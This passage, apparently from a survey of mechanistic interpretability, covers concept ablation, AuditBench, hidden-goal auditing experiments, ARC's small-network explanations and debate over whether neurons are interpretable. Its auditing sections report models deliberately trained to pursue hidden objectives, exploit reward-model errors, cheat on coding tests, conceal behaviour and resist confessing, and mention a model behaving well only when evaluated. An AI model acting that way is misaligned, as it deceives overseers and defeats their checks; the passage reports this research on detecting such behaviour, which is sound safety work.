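One test involved emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some of the directions the researchers found were active on text about violence, crime or secrets. With PCA, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in a Qwen model and 6 in a Mistral model, and both models could still write insecure code. CAFT models were much less misaligned than other models that wrote equally insecure code, so training on fewer examples did not explain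 the improvement. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random ones or the highest-ranked ones.

In other tests, a misleading pattern held throughout the training data and was reversed in the test data. In one, a model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun when gender and profession were correlated. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. Autoencoders did better than PCA in these tests, one of the few comparisons in which they have beaten a simpler way of finding directions. CAFT failed on a task that required separating two closely related grammatical concepts.

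The researchers do not say that CAFT is the best way to solve these problems, and for emergent misalignment they think adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better. CAFT's advantage therefore depends on the rule against changing the data, and on whether developers will face situations where they can't change it. They give the example of a model that behaves well whenever it is evaluated, so developers never see the behaviour they would need to correct.

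The results also left open why CAFT works. A commenter pointed out that setting an activation to zero along a direction doesn't necessarily move the model away from the concept. If the usual value is negative, zero is an increase, and CAFT might work like preventative steering, which adds the unwanted trait during training. One of the researchers replied with new experiments that separated the change in activations from the change in gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it had no effect, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the full method's effect. Casademunt and Juang had tried ablating gradients earlier in the project and abandoned the idea.

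## Open-ended discovery or targeted hypotheses

CAFT combines two ways of searching a model. Software proposes directions without anyone naming a concept, and a person then decides which to remove. Researchers disagree about which step should come first and how often an open-ended search finds something that a well-chosen hypothesis would have missed.

### Two searches of one model

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to be sceptical of AI regulation only when asked about specific legislation. An investigator who doesn't know this could look for the behaviour through an open-ended search or by testing specific hypotheses.

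In a targeted study, the investigator starts with a guess about what the model represents, such as political bias. They write passages for and against regulation, collect the model's activations on both sets, and train a linear probe to separate them. They can run the probe while the model discusses a bill. Because the examples are labeled, the investigator can measure how often the probe is wrong. But an investigator who had guessed party loyalty instead would have written different passages and might have found nothing.

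In an unsupervised study, researchers decompose a model's activations first and interpret the parts afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their models on 50 generic prompts, put the activations through a sparse autoencoder, and had a language model discard latents that concerned only grammar or formed no coherent theme. The remaining latents included some for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The researchers didn't have to guess these topics in advance, but a latent can be active without affecting the model's behavior.

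Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, measured how serious this problem is. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields such as brand and colour. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the fields. Some copies also learned to explain their decisions, either correctly or by citing fields that the rule ignored. A language model saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest:

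| Extra information | No explanation trained | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's continuation of "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Relevance patching refines gradient attribution, which estimates how much a small change to each field would shift the model's output towards "yes" or "no". Relevance patching scores separated the fields in the rule from the others with an AUROC above 0.79, while scores based on the latents were at chance, about 0.50. The latents showed that the car's colour was represented, but not whether the decision depended on it.

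The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind had trained them before the models learned their rules, so they may have had no latent for what changed. Many real audits would have the same limitation. Gradient attribution also fits neither procedure neatly, because the investigator has to choose an output to explain but doesn't have to name a concept.

### Latents for what a model knows

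The entity-recognition latents are a favourite example of unsupervised discovery. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each latent *j* in the Gemma Scope autoencoders, they calculated how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones:

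$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

A latent that is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones scores 0.85 for players, the difference between the two. If it scores 0.30 for songs, its overall score is 0.30, because the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. They reversed the subtraction to find latents for known names. The best latents were in the middle layers and separated known from unknown names in all four types. One was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

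To test whether the model used these latents, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they steered with the "unknown" latent, the model declined to answer almost every time. Because the steering was about twice the size of the usual activation, they compared it with ten random latents at the same strength. They also altered the weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The weight change is better evidence than the steering because it doesn't depend on pushing the activations far outside their normal range.

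Ferrando and colleagues then looked for the mechanism. Later attention heads normally attend to a name to retrieve facts about it, and the "unknown" latent reduced that attention. The effects on refusal were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

This was only partly an open-ended search. The autoencoder learned its dictionary without labels, but the researchers picked the latents using a labelled set of known and unknown names. They could have used the same labels to train a probe or calculate a difference in means, and random latents are a much easier baseline to beat than either. Nobody had specified the connection to refusal in advance. The dictionary came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions about unknown names, so the chat model apparently reused an existing signal.

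### The hidden-goal experiment

The experiment by Marks and colleagues mentioned earlier, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), was a more demanding test because the investigators did not know what they were looking for. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, and it began exploiting others described in the documents, although training had never rewarded this. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

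Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not. The successful teams inspected autoencoder latents, tried to trick the model into revealing its objective, and read the training data. The result shows that deeper access helped, but with only four teams, each using several tools, it doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

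A follow-up comparison with semantic search made the autoencoders look less necessary. Semantic search converts a query and every document into vectors and returns the documents closest in meaning, even if they share no words with the query. Marks later described semantic search as a good baseline for this task. It requires the training data, while an autoencoder requires the model's weights, so an autoencoder could still help an outside auditor if the developer won't share the data.

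### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovery than to detection or steering. Their argument relies on calling a concept "unknown" when the researcher doesn't know that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor may understand surprise but not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Their main example is Movva and colleagues' method for generating such hypotheses. It trains an autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or direct prompting did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

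Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude plans rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the next line. Anthropic confirmed the plan by intervening on this latent.

Only the second example is mechanistic interpretability. The first is about headlines, and the autoencoder could be an excellent tool for analysing text without revealing anything about how a language model works. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone might reasonably think the most important problems involve concepts people can already name. Marks comes close to this view, attributing only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated and most of the rest to controlling known ones. In the same discussion, Nanda leaned towards making discovery the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides.

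Another participant compared autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which can suggest useful groupings without finding the "true" ones, but doubted that autoencoders were better at suggesting hypotheses than methods that need no access to the model's internals. The right test of the proposal is whether autoencoders beat other discovery methods, just as they had to beat other detection methods. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain language-model pipeline is competitive with an autoencoder pipeline on one discovery task, finding differences between two models.

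### Comparing auditing tools

AuditBench repeats the hidden-goal experiment on a larger scale, with an AI investigator instead of human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each tool, and an investigation succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

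| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated safety tests | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Autoencoders provided little benefit on the four types of model, except for the bias against AI regulation. On one version of the model with this bias, the investigator succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with autoencoder latents. But it succeeded 14 times with an activation oracle, a type of activation verbaliser, and 15 times with either prefilling or raw text.

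Sometimes the latents contained the answer and the investigator missed it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its latents pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, and a stronger one would probably make better use of such hints.

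The leading tool, raw text completion, also had an advantage that real auditors may not have. It worked best on models trained with documents, where it found up to 87% of the behaviours, probably because the models continued the text in the style of those documents. It helped only modestly on models trained with conversations, and most of that gain disappeared after the tougher training against confessing.

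Later work makes the ranking look less secure. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a rebuilt version of the honesty tool, which had performed worst in the table. On the models trained with documents, the rebuilt tool found 83% to 91% of the behaviours, roughly level with the best prompting tool, while the original found 35% to 39%. A better implementation might also help autoencoders.

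Some of the models may also have had little hidden behaviour to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, which this check did not cover.

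How researchers train a behaviour into a model can affect how often interpretability tools identify it, even when the behaviour is equally strong. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16% in models trained to imitate another model's answers. Autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with its original version, which an auditor of a frontier model may not have.

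How much a tool helps also depends on the behaviour being investigated. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted clinical biases in models and found that all three of its interpretability tools helped an auditor discover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to discover. Because results vary this much, a tool's average performance is a poor guide to how well it would work on a new model.

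### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for strange behaviour in ordinary models instead. For each of many prompts, mostly taken from real conversations, a language model read 30 responses and flagged anything unexpected. It then proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The code returned whole numbers from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names, and only once after the investigator changed them to "a" and "b". A full investigation like this costs about one or two dollars. It is open-ended at first and targeted afterwards, and it never uses the model's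 activations. But it can only find behaviour that appears in the responses, so it would miss a goal that the model successfully hid.

The researchers used these experiments to test whether interpretability tools could help Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predict whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. *Pando* had found much the same gap between what a model represents and what its decision depends on.

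Karvonen and colleagues also suggest why the same kinds of tools seem to work better on planted behaviour. Narrow training often leaves a concept active where it doesn't belong, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. The cause of Gemma's mistake was visible, but it was among many other things the model was representing.

A defender of open-ended discovery could reply that this test supplied the hypothesis, whereas the tools are supposed to suggest one. The researchers examined that defence using four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. This evidence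 is limited, because there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. Still, it counts against the claim that these tools find what nobody would think of, and Peng and colleagues' proposal now seems to narrow the case for autoencoders more than it defends it.

In their main test, Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not change them, because an intervention could come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to forecast. This rule excluded an important use of internals, since Ferrando and colleagues' best evidence came from changing latents that the search had identified.

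## Toy models or production models

*Pando* could show that autoencoder latents were no help because the researchers had chosen the hidden rules themselves. Nobody has known rules to check against in a production model, so some researchers prefer networks small enough to check weight by weight. They also argue that a method that fails on a network with a few hundred parameters is unlikely to work on one with hundreds of billions. Others doubt that findings from tiny networks will hold for large ones.

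### Two influential small networks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. The networks learned to use superposition when the features were rarely active. Take three features stored in two numbers, with directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network multiplies the stored numbers by that feature's direction, adds up the results and sets any negative total to zero:

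| Active features | Stored numbers | Totals | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, but it recovers two at only half strength.

The toy-model experiments showed that superposition can happen and roughly when. Many researchers then assumed that superposition was also why neurons in large models respond to unrelated things, and much of the case for sparse autoencoders depended on that assumption.

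The other example is the network that learned clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60, or 2 o'clock. A network can get this result by multiplying waves:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Nanda and colleagues found that their network added numbers using waves of several frequencies. This let them measure the method forming during training, before the network got better at sums it hadn't seen. Nanda now expects larger models to contain a long tail of messy rules alongside such tidy algorithms.

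### ARC's standard for an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, thinks ambitious researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks for them to practise on. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Large language models can easily do such tasks too, so ARC considers understanding these networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model.

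ARC suspects that disagreement about what a full explanation is is one reason for the neglect. It defines an explanation of a trained network as an estimate of how well the network performs, worked out from the weights without running the network on examples. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, someone who has not looked at the weights might estimate its accuracy at 10%, which counts as a very crude estimate.

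To judge whether an estimate is any good, ARC compares it with ordinary testing. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, running it on *n* random inputs gives an average squared error of

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, testing it on a thousand random inputs typically estimates its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points, and testing it on ten thousand to within about 0.2. A computer can run a tiny network a thousand times almost instantly. An explanation meets the standard if it yields an estimate at least as accurate with the same amount of computation.

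One reason to calculate an estimate from a model's weights, even though testing is an easier way to get one, is that testing reveals almost nothing about very rare events. If a model did something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million tests would almost certainly miss it, but a calculation from the weights might not. ARC says that it cares more about applications like this than about understanding for its own sake.

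### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through receives two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and has to say which is second-largest, meaning the smaller one. It reads the numbers one at a time and has two neurons, whose activations, *h*, it updates after each number:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_2$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and *h* starts at zero. The network picks the position with the higher score. The three matrices contain two, four and four weights, which makes ten parameters.

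It is easiest to start with a perfect version that ARC built by hand:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Given 3 and then 5, this network works as follows:

1. After the 3, the neurons would be 3 and −3, and ReLU makes them 3 and 0.
2. After the 5, the first neuron is −3 + 5 = 2. The second would be 3 − 5 = −2, so ReLU sets it to 0.
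3. The scores are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

In general, the first neuron ends up as the amount by which *x*₁ exceeds *x*₀, and the second as the amount by which *x*₀ exceeds *x*₁. At least one of them is always zero.

The trained network has weights with the same signs but less tidy sizes. Because ReLU only ever passes a value on or blocks it, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the second score minus the first is a simple sum:

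$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1, \qquad a_0, a_1 > 0$$

The network should pick the second number exactly when *x*₀ is larger, so Δ should be positive then and negative otherwise. In four of the wedges, ARC could prove that Δ always has the right sign by checking which coefficient is larger. The line where the inputs are equal runs through the other two wedges. The network would be perfect there only if *a*₀ and *a*₁ matched exactly, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

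The network therefore changes its answer along a line that is tilted slightly away from *x*₀ = *x*₁, by about 1/4,096 of a radian. It makes mistakes in the thin slivers between the two lines, one on each side of the origin. The test inputs are random and equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle:

$$\frac{2 \times 1/4096}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

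This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

ARC also has a stricter test, which it calls surprise accounting. It counts, in bits, the facts about the weights that someone had to look up to build the explanation. One bit is a yes-or-no check that could have gone either way. The signs and rough sizes of the weights take 14 bits, and comparing the coefficients in four wedges takes 4. Two pairs of coefficients each agree to one part in 2,048, which is so unlikely by chance that each pair adds 11 bits. The total is about 40 bits. ARC calls an explanation complete if it uses no more bits than training used to select the network, and it thinks 40 plausibly meets this condition. The rule prevents someone from passing off a list of everything the network does as an explanation.

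### The network with 432 parameters

Checking every region stops working quickly, because the number of regions grows exponentially as the network processes more steps. ARC's three examples of the second-largest task show how fast the difficulty increases:

| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | ARC's estimate from the weights | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
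| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling | 99%, with more neurons |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region separately. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure of this than for the smallest one.

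For the model with 432 parameters, the researchers turned to ordinary interpretability and looked for features. One neuron roughly tracks the largest number up to the step before last (or zero, if none is positive), and another tracks how much the latest completed step raised that maximum. Three more neurons track values relative to the latest input. One tracks the largest number so far, and the other two track what the largest would be if one earlier input were left out. Maximums that leave out one input are useful for the task. In the sequence 2, 9, 5, the largest number is 9 if you leave out the 2 or the 5, but 5 if you leave out the 9, so 9 must be the largest and 5 the second-largest.

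ARC then built its own network that computes all ten "leave-one-out" maximums. It needs 22 neurons, but the trained network has only 16, and 11 of those have mostly dense connections that the researchers couldn't match to any part of their design. The approximations they used for the first five neurons also get worse as the neurons get more complicated. ARC challenged others to estimate the trained network's accuracy as well as sampling does, which it would consider a major breakthrough.

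Readers on LessWrong found patterns in the network's activations. One closely fitted the activations of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. Another found that the activations follow a spiral whose angle represents position, with a smaller correction for whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone replied asking for an estimate of the network's accuracy, and said this would require deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them. The reader got closer by working out which neurons are switched off at each step, since the rest of the calculation is then linear, but wasn't sure that this met the challenge.

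In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, an August talk on ARC's work, Hilton (2026) still described the networks as uninterpreted and said that matching sampling can be surprisingly difficult. He presented matching sampling as a practical intermediate target on the way to complete understanding.

ARC's results make it seem less likely that anyone will fully explain a production model soon. They matter much less for pragmatic work, because a developer can use a probe without being able to estimate a model's accuracy from its weights. ARC's approach also differs from what most people mean by interpretability. The goal is an algorithm that produces good estimates, whether or not anyone understands its steps. ARC itself calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

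### What carries over to larger models

Pragmatic researchers worry that a finding in a tiny network may be a quirk of that network. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends exploring in settings that resemble future systems. A network that ranks ten numbers bears little resemblance to such systems, because it has no goals, cannot recognise a test, and doesn't write out its reasoning.

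Some findings from small models have carried over to larger ones. Induction heads appear in two-layer transformers and in much larger ones. OpenAI's team used a weight-sparse transformer to predict a mistake with long nested lists, and dense models made the same mistake. In both cases researchers checked the larger models, which is more convincing than assuming that the small one was typical.

The argument that large models must be harder is also incomplete, because a large model contains more to explain but its individual parts may be easier to interpret. ARC's trained network has only 16 neurons, while the clean solution ARC found uses 22, so some of the network's untidiness may come from lack of room. A model with millions of neurons might use separate neurons for separate jobs. Failure to explain a cramped network is therefore imperfect evidence about a larger one, although a complete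 explanation of the larger one would still have to account for how all its neurons work together.

### Cammarata's case that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this is roughly what happened to the field's view of neurons. Cammarata, who worked on the original Circuits research at OpenAI and is now at Goodfire, says that much of the field, including him, misread the early evidence for superposition and was persuaded by it.

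Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network whose last layer had almost no neurons that people could interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He attributes the original result to design faults that made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the neurons look harder to interpret than they were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to specific cars. If superposition were the explanation, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things.

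Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature that seemed to be spread across several dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and that he knows of no other published example with the right structure.

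Most of the rest is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's function expands by small, sensible steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated functions.

The 2022 toy model showed that networks use superposition under certain conditions. Cammarata disputes whether neurons in real networks do, which doesn't contradict that result. Others had already warned against treating neurons that respond to several features as proof of superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways a neuron can do this without superposition. The simplest is that the features' directions don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8)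 and (0.8, −0.6) each affect both of two neurons, but there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere.

### Neuron poles and the 90% estimate

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model with 32 billion parameters, have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

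A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction matters because recent language models use gated neurons, which multiply two values together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Here *x* is the neuron's input, and *g* and *u* are two sets of weights. SiLU works as a gate, letting large positive values through almost unchanged and shrinking negative ones to nearly zero. When the gate is open, the sign of *u*·*x* determines the sign of the activation *a*. The neuron adds *a* times a fixed direction to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes in the opposite direction from a positive one. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the gate value and *u*·*x* can each be positive or negative, and that the four combinations sometimes do quite different things.

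Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one job and the exceptions are spread independently, both poles meet that standard in about 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may do one thing when positive and another when negative. Describing each pole separately is reasonable for a gated neuron, but it doesn't show that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

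The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata treats it as rough. The auditor has to decide how many weak activations to consider and how closely two uses must be related to count as one job. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats, for instance. Tools can also make a neuron seem to have more unrelated jobs than it does. One tool analysed only the preceding text, so a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that in those cases it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat". He added a number partly because early reviewers wanted one, and he warns against optimising it.

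Earlier projects reported far worse results. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic also scored neurons in a one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. He thinks better tools and more modern models account for the difference. If he is right, the one-layer model was a poor guide to large ones, which is the risk that critics of toy models worry about.

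*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows that what a neuron appears to do can depend on whether researchers look at its inputs or its outputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote one of the Gospels, so its output is consistent even though its inputs seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent related concepts. Individual neurons may therefore be readable while the computation is still spread across many of them.

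### Measurements on larger models

Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts. A router chooses only some of the experts to process each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

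They then traced what activated each neuron and how later parts of the network used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though the team acknowledges that some have several unrelated functions. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations word by word, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron.

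Arora, Wu and colleagues, including Schwettmann of Transluce, found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the latents of sparse autoencoders do. Researchers can therefore trace circuits through neurons without first training an autoencoder.

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model, however. A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, it measured how many neurons the model had to keep active on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Four families of dense models gave these results:

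| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose steeply, to 286,000 for a single token. Examining each of those for one second would take more than three days.

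The group also suspects that the router makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more specialised than they are. If the router sends an expert only similar tokens, the expert's neurons will look specialised whatever they do. In two such models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The group hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

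The group's data don't fully support the title of its post. A model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each neuron had one clear function. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim. Its existing results are better evidence against the hope that readable neurons will make whole computations short enough to read.

### Disagreement over what clean neurons would mean

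Even if MLP neurons are clean, other parts of the network could use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary. She draws on her own toy models, in which networks had to compute with compressed features as well as store them. She argues that if every part of a network used superposition, the interference would create too much noise, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. She also notes that Goodfire's parameter decomposition found fewer active subcomponents than the model had MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues' best-known toy model mainly had to store and recover features, so it resembles the residual stream more than it resembles neurons that compute. On this view, the original result may have been right, but researchers may have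 applied it to the wrong part of the transformer.

Prominent researchers were less enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay than many of its readers were. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives three of their reactions. Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

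Potts's word "hunch" fairly described a self-declared working hypothesis in October, but less so after Goodfire published its measurements in November. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe, while ARC wants an account precise enough to predict how well the network performs. In the 432-parameter network, ARC had approximate formulas for five of the 16 neurons, which is more than a verbal description gives, but it still couldn't estimate the network's accuracy as well as sampling does. Cammarata accepts that his findings are not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

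## Choosing which behaviours to explain

In early studies of language models, researchers mostly chose to explain short behaviours that they could score from a single output token and that seemed likely to have a tidy circuit. Success on these behaviours is weak evidence of how often the same methods would work on others.

### Behaviours with simple rules

In 2022 Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation behind the indirect object circuit, asked the public to suggest more behaviours to explain. Each behaviour had to occur in ordinary training text, GPT-2 Small had to show it, and a simple rule had to describe it, ideally one that someone could write as a Python function. One of its best examples was forming acronyms. After "Big Government Agency (", the model writes "BGA", and the rule is to join the first letters of the capitalised words.

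The researchers who traced the indirect object circuit called their work "streetlight interpretability" because they were studying behaviours they could already see clearly. They thought their task was probably unrepresentative, and suspected that most behaviours come from many small rules of thumb spread across the model.

The bias could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of a model's behaviours have tidy circuits, and a method can explain 80% of those but only 5% of the rest. It would then explain 12.5% of all behaviours. But if 90% of the behaviours researchers choose to study have tidy circuits, the method will succeed 72.5% of the time. Readers can correct for this only if they know how the researchers chose the behaviours and how often they failed to explain them. Anthropic's team gave some of that information when it said that attribution graphs provided satisfying insight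 for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, developed this criticism in his 2023 *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*. He complained that the best-known papers did not explain how their tasks were chosen, so some of the results might have come from trying many tasks and reporting the ones that worked. A network also contains so many neurons and possible subnetworks that researchers can find some that fit an attractive story. He worried that rewarding such examples would lead the field to develop methods that do well in the best case instead of the average or worst case.

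Casper's more basic objection was that the mechanisms for these tasks were too easy to guess. If a person can write a short program for a task, they already have a good idea of what to look for in the network. People use deep learning for problems where nobody can write the program, so he did not expect dangerous failures in advanced systems to have such simple mechanisms.

The usual reply is that a young field has to start where it can succeed. On an easy task, researchers can tell whether a new method works before they rely on it for something harder. A simple task can also have a surprising mechanism, such as the backup heads in the indirect object circuit.

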